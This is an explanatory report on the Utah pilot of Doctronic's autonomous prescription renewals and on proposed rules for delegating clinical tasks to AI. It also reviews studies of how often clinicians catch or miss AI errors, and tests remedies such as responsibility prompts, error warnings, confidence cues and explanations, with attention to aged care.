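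In its memorandum, the office concedes part of the board's case. A full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic's software may have only the prescription history and the patient's answers. The office nevertheless recommended that the company encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for several others. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. The proposed questions cover bruising and possible signs of bleeding in the brain but not recent falls, which are among the first things a nurse would ask an 84-year-old on apixaban about.

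The patient's usual doctor doesn't receive an alert about the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it also sends its data to Surescripts, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A doctor who expected a patient to return when her tablets ran out could lose the chance to examine her.

Utah extended the approach in October 2026, when it approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Michelle Mello had warned about this kind of "scope creep", although she considered most of Doctronic's drugs low risk. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft state law, published in November, that would treat the company behind a clinical AI system as a provider and would not shield it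 from malpractice claims. The law would settle more of the liability question than the pilot agreements do.

### The conditions Liu and Liu propose

Liu and Liu would allow an AI tool to take delegated action only with written limits and evidence from the place where it is used. Their first requirement is an automation scope of practice, a document stating what the tool may do and under which conditions. It resembles the rules on what a nurse may do without a doctor, but it applies to one task in one workflow.

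*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how an organisation could write rules for delegating clinical tasks to AI. Staff divide the work into tasks and rate each for clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the patient's circumstances. They then decide who may act on the output and when a case needs a second review. Some tasks remain with a physician, including those where a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

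The scope of software that renews blood-pressure tablets in a residential home might cover residents whose dose hasn't changed for six months and whose recent readings are within a set range. It might exclude anyone who has fallen, fainted or come back from hospital in the past month. It would also specify who receives the cases the software refers, because a referral at 2 a.m. is useless if nobody is there to act on it.

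Liu and Liu also want an autonomy safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is safe enough for the authority it has. The evidence has to come from the particular deployment. Good results among 50-year-olds using an app at home would not be enough for the residential home, where people take more medicines and staff answer some of the questions for them. The safety case also has to state the remaining risks. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* adds that it should identify the accountable reviewers, how quickly they must respond, and what would reduce or end the tool's authority.

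The last requirement is rules for taking authority away. Under Liu and Liu's proposal, an organisation withholds an action, downgrades it to a lower level of autonomy or suspends it when the supporting conditions fail. In the residential home, managers might

- withhold renewal for one resident after a fall, even though the software still works normally;
- downgrade every renewal to human approval if the on-call doctor can't take referrals that night;
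- suspend the tool after a serious error, or after an update that nobody has tested locally.

Utah's agreement meets some of these conditions. It has a defined list of drugs, monthly reports and triggers for referral, and the state can end it at any time. But its benchmarks include no minimum agreement rate, and its phases only ever reduce review. If disagreements rose in phase three, officials would have to decide to use their general powers to restore full review. An automatic rule would be better, because officials who have publicly backed a pilot may be slow to restrict it.

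Liu and Liu want independent tests of how much work their proposals would take, and their examples don't show that delegated action is safe. For a small care home, the developer or an industry body would probably have to write most of the safety case, and the home would confirm that its residents and staffing match the case's assumptions.

### Rare but serious errors

Small pilots are bad at finding rare but disastrous mistakes, which high average accuracy can hide. If a tool causes no serious harm in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. That limit would be 1.2% for the 250 patients in Utah's phase one and 0.24% for all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. At a rate of 0.24%, a million renewals would seriously harm 2,400 people.

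Supporters can fairly reply that nobody knows the equivalent rate for hurried doctors approving renewals from a queue. A ban would also stop regulators from collecting the evidence they need. It makes sense to start with decisions whose mistakes somebody can notice and reverse, then expand as the evidence grows. Renewing an antihistamine meets that test much better than renewing a blood thinner.

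Software can also repeat the same mistake across many patients. A tired doctor may miss a drug interaction in one patient, but a faulty rule would miss it in every patient until someone corrected it. Correcting software is easier than retraining thousands of doctors, but someone has to detect the fault first, and a 5% monthly sample could miss one that affects only a few frail patients.

### Patients who want a person

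Many people would rather have a human involved. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health-care provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis and recommending treatment. Attitudes may have changed since. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but his customers had already chosen an AI service, so their repeat use isn't strong evidence of how other people feel.

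Letting patients opt out answers much of this objection, as long as they have a practical alternative. Patients in Utah can ask for a physician during the renewal process. But they would have little real choice about using AI if a clinic closed its ordinary renewal service to save money or made them wait three weeks for a doctor.

Choice is harder to protect in aged care. A provider may select the system for the whole home, and a resident with dementia may be unable to object or answer the software's questions. A care worker could answer for her, but one who joined last week won't know whether she has become more confused since starting a medicine. For some residents, a doctor's visit about tablets is also one of their few conversations with someone from outside the home.

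An older person is sometimes better off stopping a tablet they have taken safely for 20 years. Doctronic's software can refer a case if something seems wrong, but it can't change the treatment plan, and a resident with steady blood pressure and no complaints might never trigger a referral. A regular medication review by a doctor or pharmacist could identify such a case, provided the home doesn't let the automatic renewals replace the review.

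## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

All four positions depend on how often people catch AI errors. The more errors clinicians catch, the more a named reviewer protects patients. If they miss most of them, the reviewer's signature mainly determines who is blamed, and letting software make some decisions alone would reduce safety less than it seems to. Researchers have usually studied this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In most of these experiments, clinicians followed much of it. They also ignored a lot of correct advice, and few researchers have measured either mistake in ordinary care.

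### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for describing findings on breast images. The simulated AI suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

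| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong AI suggestions better than their juniors did, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That figure is imprecise because the group had only five people.

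The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong AI suggestions with the help from right ones. Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone read the mammograms without AI, so the gap can't be split into the two effects. If these readers would have scored 70% alone, right suggestions added about 10 points and wrong ones took away about 50. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the category guides the next step in care and is not a diagnosis.

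*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the AI made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than tools in clinical use make, and that nothing depended on the readings. The frequent errors should have made the radiologists suspicious, but the lack of consequences may have made them careless, so the experiment could understate or overstate the problem. It is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it can't show how often this happens in patient care.

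Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the alarm. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

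### Bad advice from software or from a colleague

Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses might be harder to mislead. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

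Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The training did not fully protect these physicians from the errors, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

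Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information, not a bias specific to advice from machines. A doctor who gets a wrong answer from a senior colleague may also make a mistake, and that isn't called automation bias.

The trial can't separate automation bias from other causes of lost accuracy, because its control group received good advice from the same software. A physician who ignored every planted error would still have had less help than the control group. Two more groups would separate the causes. One would work without advice, which would show how far the planted errors pulled physicians below their unaided level. The other would receive the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's opinion. If physicians lost as much accuracy under either label, the cause would be bad advice in general, while a larger loss with the AI label would point to automation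 bias.

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), had already made the second of these comparisons. The researchers gave each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis for each. Six of the suggestions were correct and two were wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

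Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, although the experiment could have missed a small difference and it, too, had no group working without advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, yet followed it just as often. So a hospital can't assume that staff who say they distrust a tool will check it carefully.

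Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected the advice both times. But each radiologist saw only two wrong suggestions, and if all of them had an even chance of resisting each one, about 25% would fall into each group by luck. The figures are therefore little help in identifying which radiologists are more easily misled and need watching.

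A larger randomised study found a loss similar to that in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points, according to *From model failure to system harm*, an article on health-care AI safety.

Banning AI would not stop clinicians from following bad advice, because they also follow bad advice from people. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case before they ask someone else about it. Software, by contrast, may offer an answer before the doctor has formed a view, and it can do so for every patient.

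### When the software flags nothing

The experiments so far mostly concern commission errors, or acting on wrong advice. Omission errors, or missing something the AI failed to flag, are harder to study because there is no prompt on the screen to accept or reject. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied them by tracking the eye movements of 10 mammogram readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience.

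In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately chose many on which the AI failed. It missed something in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked at those cases less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

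This is a small study, and 14 misses in 60 mammograms is a far higher rate than a reader would meet in a screening clinic. But the eye-tracking data suggest that the error happened because readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was less to look for. A radiologist still has the whole image on the screen. In a residential home where staff enter a room at night only when a sensor raises an alarm, nobody checks on a resident whose fall the sensor misses.

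### Nurses, and doctors who saw the results

Nearly all of this research is about doctors, so a recent pilot study of mostly nurses is useful. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) surveyed 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, recruited through an online survey company. Participants read 21 short cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which they accepted or rejected and rated for trust. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong.

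Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), so around 40% of the recommendations they accepted were wrong. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, so many of them apparently felt some doubt but accepted the recommendation anyway.

The participants also learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. This gave them plenty of evidence that the tool was wrong about half the time, but their trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases. Nurses on a real shift rarely get such quick and clear feedback.

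Choudhury and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it has several limits. The AI was wrong in 52% of cases, more often than any useful product would be. The researchers did not check participants' professional registration, and they counted 50 missing answers as rejections. The cases also asked about diagnosis, which is not most nurses' main job. That is partly a reason to take the result seriously, because a nurse alone in a residential home at night may have to judge software's advice on such questions.

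Physicians can also be slow to learn from results that contradict AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's result straight away.

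The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label but only 56% of those with the "low" label. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians failed to realise that too. Following the label at first was reasonable because they had no other information, but it is worrying that they still believed it after 60 results. Because they treated fewer of the "low" patients, they also had fewer chances to see that the label was wrong.

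### Ignoring correct advice

The opposite error is under-reliance, failing to use the tool's advice when it is right. For example, a nurse who has seen many false alarms from fall-risk software may ignore a correct high rating.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found that under-reliance was the main problem. The dermatologists judged 24 sets of skin images by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong in five cases and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate.

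In one study, AI help raised dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have scored 79% by copying the AI's answers. When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time. When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer 86% of the time. In total, dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice only 82 times.

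The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a doctor who moved most of the way towards the AI's correct answer might get no credit. Even so, these results are very different from those on mammograms. This may be partly because the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But the tasks and the specialists were different too, so the comparison can't show whether the order mattered.

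A Swedish study found both errors in the same people. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students. Participants had to classify each eardrum as normal or as showing one of two forms of otitis media, an inflammation of the middle ear. They judged all the photographs first on their own and then with "AI" suggestions that one of the researchers had made up. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

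Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct suggestions, but fell from 41% to 25% on the three with incorrect suggestions. Participants felt no less confident about those three than before. On the same three, the most experienced physicians lost about as many points as the students, falling from 56% to 36% while the students fell from 35% to 17%.

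The results suggest that participants could hardly tell a good correction from a bad one. They switched to the right answer 51% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and to a wrong answer 54% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Some of the switching to wrong answers was just people changing their minds on a second look, since they also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. The AI made only three wrong suggestions, so the 54% could easily be different for another set of photographs. The tool helped mainly because it was right six times as often as it was wrong, and the participants' skill at choosing when to believe it seems to have contributed very little.

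In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could use it, and under-reliance may also help explain why. The researchers proposed that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

### How often the AI has to be right

A simple formula connects these results to the question of whether a tool is worth using. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a₁* the clinician's accuracy when it is right, and *a₂* the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. The clinician's expected accuracy with the tool is then

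*p* × *a₁* + (1 − *p*) × *a₂*

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as it was in the 40 test mammograms, their expected accuracy is 0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%. If it is right 95% of the time, their expected accuracy at the same two rates is 76.7%.

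Whether the tool helps depends on how accurate the radiologists would be without it, which nobody measured. If they would be right 70% of the time, the tool breaks even when the AI's accuracy, *p*, is (0.70 − 0.198) / (0.797 − 0.198), or about 84%. An AI that was right less often than that would make these radiologists less accurate, even though they were free to ignore it.

Now suppose they read 1,000 mammograms with an AI that is right 95% of the time. They get about 757 right of the 950 for which the AI's suggestion is correct, but only 10 of the 50 for which it is wrong. Their total of about 767 is more than the 700 they would have gotten right alone, so the AI raises their average accuracy even though they miss 40 of its 50 errors.

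The average is also almost useless for telling whether human review works. If the radiologists caught none of the 50 errors, their total would fall from 767 to 757, a drop of one percentage point. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy might never find out that its reviewers were catching no errors.

The tool helps some patients and harms others. If the AI's errors fell on mammograms of ordinary difficulty, radiologists working alone would have read about 35 of those 50 correctly, compared with 10 when they used the AI. So about 25 patients would get a wrong reading because of the tool, while 92 others would get a right reading instead of a wrong one. That is a better result overall, but the 25 would still have a reasonable complaint.

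*a₁* and *a₂* probably vary, although these calculations hold them fixed. People tend to monitor a reliable system less closely, so *a₂* may fall as the tool improves. Real AI errors may also be concentrated in cases that are hard for everyone. In the eardrum study, the wrong suggestions were on hard photographs, and participants working alone got only 41% of them right.

If a study measures people before and after they see the AI's advice, there is no need to assume an unaided score. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* did this with X-rays, as did the eardrum and skin studies. The break-even point is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from correct advice.

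| Study | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI must be right at least this often to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | +16 points | −16 points | 50% |
| Küper and colleagues, skin images | +3 points | −7 points | 70% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, X-rays | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 26% |

The thresholds are rough, but they differ too much for one accuracy figure to suit every tool. LeadingAge's request for at least 95% accuracy would be stricter than necessary for some uses. It might be too lenient for others, because the formula weights a missed cancer the same as a needless repeat scan.

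There has been one attempt to set a minimum accuracy for AI in nursing. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) used a simulation to estimate that AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when novice nurses do complex tasks. But the data on how far people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and the main version of the model assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, and no provider should use 89% as a standard.

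### Evidence from ordinary hospital care

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together. About 86% reported favourable results, but many took place in controlled settings, and relatively few looked at outcomes that matter to patients. Researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

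The best evidence from practice is the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Radiologists can therefore be prone to automation bias and still do better on average with a good tool. The trial was not designed to measure how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, describes an older study of mistakes that software made about real patients. Clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Giving an unnecessary blood thinner to a frail person who falls often is a serious mistake. Still, these clinicians caught far more errors than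 the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because they had information from the patient as well as the heart tracing.

Routine use of AI might also weaken the skills clinicians need to notice its errors. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

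Even careful clinicians are badly placed to notice some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers evaluated it. At the University of Michigan, only 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse or doctor who sees one alert at a time can tell that a patient doesn't have sepsis, but can't easily work out how many cases the software has missed across the hospital.

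Hospitals could count how often staff overrule a tool, but the number is hard to interpret. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero could mean either that staff accept everything or that the tool is accurate. Physicians in Utah agreed with Doctronic's software at a high rate, which is ambiguous for the same reason. Without an independent check of the same cases, nobody can tell how often the physicians were right to agree.

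### Aged care

Very little research has examined whether aged-care staff notice AI errors. The closest experiment concerns wounds, which nurses in residential homes often treat. Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge whether the skin around a wound showed maceration, a softening caused by too much moisture. According to Tajima's summary, correct AI advice raised the odds of a right answer about tenfold, and wrong advice made people significantly less accurate. Staff with more work experience were less likely to follow wrong advice.

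Another wound study, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, concludes that people with little experience, low confidence or no specialist training in wounds may gain most from AI but are also more likely to accept its mistakes. Many residential home staff fit this description. A provider that buys an AI tool to make up for a shortage of skilled nurses would be giving it to the staff least able to correct it.

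The only account from a residential provider is an anecdote. Riley, in *She became a nurse to hold a hand*, describes a mid-sized Australian provider that used AI to sort incident reports by severity. Quality staff came to trust the ratings and did fewer reviews of their own. The AI repeatedly rated a series of falls in one wing as low severity, nobody escalated them, and the provider missed the deadline for reporting to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission. Nobody found the problem until a scheduled audit. Riley runs a company that sells governance software and doesn't name the provider, so this is weak evidence, although it is what one would expect from the experiments.

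Results in aged care could well be worse than in the experiments. In nearly all of the studies, clinicians could compare the AI's answer with the mammogram, photograph or case description, whereas the nurse in the invented case had only the draft note.

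## What makes a human check work, and whether responsibility is enough

Ahpra, the GMC and most other regulators hold clinicians responsible for how they use AI, and assume that clinicians who are held responsible will check its output carefully. This is reasonable, since someone who will have to explain a mistake has a motive to look for it, but the motive doesn't help a nurse work out which of 80 notes is wrong. The few trials that have tested ways to improve checking suggest that clinicians benefit more from information about the particular case than from a reminder that they are responsible.

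### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They gave 96 physicians in China 10 written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination, half easy and half difficult. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis, rated their confidence in it, and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's, and otherwise moved on. The four groups of 24 differed in what they read on screen about responsibility.

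| Group | Message to the physicians | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The clinician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI is involved | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The clinician and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
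| Dynamic responsibility | How confident the AI is and, if the two diagnoses differ, a prompt to verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably change their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to 10 points better, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The trial couldn't reproduce real accountability. No patient was at risk, no professional board was watching, and the session took about 10 minutes, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence about how the threat of losing a licence affects accuracy, but better evidence about the effect of a statement in a policy or on a login screen that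 the user remains responsible.

The equal-responsibility group scored almost 10 points below the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (*P* = 0.07). The gap between confidence and accuracy was clearly wider in the equal-responsibility group, most likely because its physicians were confident but got half the cases wrong. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made them less vigilant, but did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

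This result has little bearing on the American Medical Association's framework, though opponents of shared liability might cite it. The physicians shared responsibility with software, which can't be held responsible, whereas the framework gives specific duties to developers and hospitals. Nobody has tested whether giving them those duties makes clinicians careless.

The dynamic group did best, beating the control group by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). In Liu and Wu's protocol, this was also the only group that saw the AI's level of confidence. That information could explain some or all of the gain, so the result does not establish that a well-timed reminder of responsibility works where a general one fails.

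Liu and Wu report accuracy across all cases, without separating those in which GPT-5.2 was wrong. If the model was right about most of these exam questions, a prompt that made physicians follow it more often would raise their scores without making them better at catching its errors. Physicians in the dynamic group did change their diagnoses more often than those in the control group. But so did the equal-responsibility group, which scored worst, so the number of changes can't fully explain the scores.

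The trial was small and open-label, meaning that participants knew what they had been told about responsibility. Liu and Wu registered it in a trial registry in June 2026, about five months after it ended. They say they had filed a plan elsewhere before collecting any data, though in the protocol they say only that they filed it before the formal analysis. In a notice attached to the paper, the journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but reminded readers that late registration can't prevent researchers from changing their outcome measures. This trial alone isn't enough reason for a provider to redesign its software.

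A prompt that appears only when the clinician and the AI disagree also misses any mistake they both make. In the invented case of the fall, the nurse hadn't formed her own view before she read the draft, so the software had nothing to compare the draft with.

### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with students and online volunteers. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark or more light cells. The simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 images, always those with the same 60/40 mix of colours.

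In the first experiment, participants who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those images. Participants told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those told nothing misclassified 29%. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. But describing a tool as "wrong for one resident in 20" instead of "95% accurate" takes no extra work and may make staff more careful.

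A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment, but barely helped in the third. There, people who saw the warning misclassified 32% of the images on which the AI was wrong, compared with 35% of those who didn't see it. People working without AI misclassified only 4%, so the AI was making an easy task harder.

More than 80% of the participants who had AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors. On average they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed about a third of its wrong suggestions. The participants were not clinicians, and a nurse with years of experience might do better, but a nurse who knows that one draft in 20 contains a mistake still has to find it.

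### Flagging the doubtful cases

A more specific cue rates each recommendation separately. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cue with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The same team's earlier trial had found that planted errors lowered the scores of similarly trained physicians by about 14 points. In the new trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

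One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw two "nudges": ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating of the particular recommendation with a coloured light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

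Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which planted errors had lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial, although the trials used different models and the comparison is rough. The score covers all six cases, so the gain on the three with errors may have been larger.

The result is promising, but the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, and planted errors may be unusually easy for software to flag. By contrast, GPT-5.1, and perhaps the other two models, might rate GPT-5.1's own mistakes as correct. Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three doctors who have each examined the patient.

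A software check also depends on what the software is given. In the invented case, three models reading only the finished note would have found nothing wrong, because the note already omitted the possible knock to the head. A model that compared the note with the care worker's dictation could have flagged the omission. For aged-care notes, this comparison would probably be more useful than a general confidence score.

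### Explanations

Developers often propose that AI explain its output so that clinicians can judge it. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023 and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Hospital clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. When the biased AI also showed which parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

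Those explanations were images, but LLMs can now give explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Only step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy, by 12.2 points over working without AI.

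Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. The reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice. It seems to have helped in other ways, partly because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%).

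The ranked list did clear harm. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. This contradicts an earlier study of heart tracings, which recommended showing several possible diagnoses to keep readers alert. A format that seems more careful can make the check worse, so developers need to test how their explanations affect users before selling them as a safeguard.

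### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

A clinician who writes down an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Sánchez proposes this as part of good reliance on AI, but nobody has measured its effects. Liu and Wu's trial can't show whether it helps, because physicians in all four groups, including the control group, made a diagnosis first.

The other evidence is mixed. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study answered first and mostly resisted the AI's advice, both good and bad, but participants in the eardrum study also answered first and were easily swayed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made little difference to their scores. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones made little difference. Making clinicians answer first may therefore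 protect them from some bad advice but also keep them from using some good advice.

A more certain benefit of the practice is that it records what the clinician thought before the software influenced them. It can also expose a missing assessment. Suppose the home's software had asked the nurse, before displaying the draft, whether she had seen the resident and whether a head injury was possible. She would have had to admit that she didn't know, and the obvious next step would have been to ask the care worker. Answering two questions after each fall would take less than a minute, but if the software asked them before every routine note, nurses would soon answer without thinking.

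### Whether the check can last

In nearly all of these experiments, participants worked for a single session and knew that researchers were studying their decisions. Ordinary reviewers have to stay careful for years while doing other work. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that greater accountability can reduce automation complacency, but so can better working conditions and less mental strain. They also warn that checks that feel like unnecessary "rubber stamping" may add to clinicians' fatigue.

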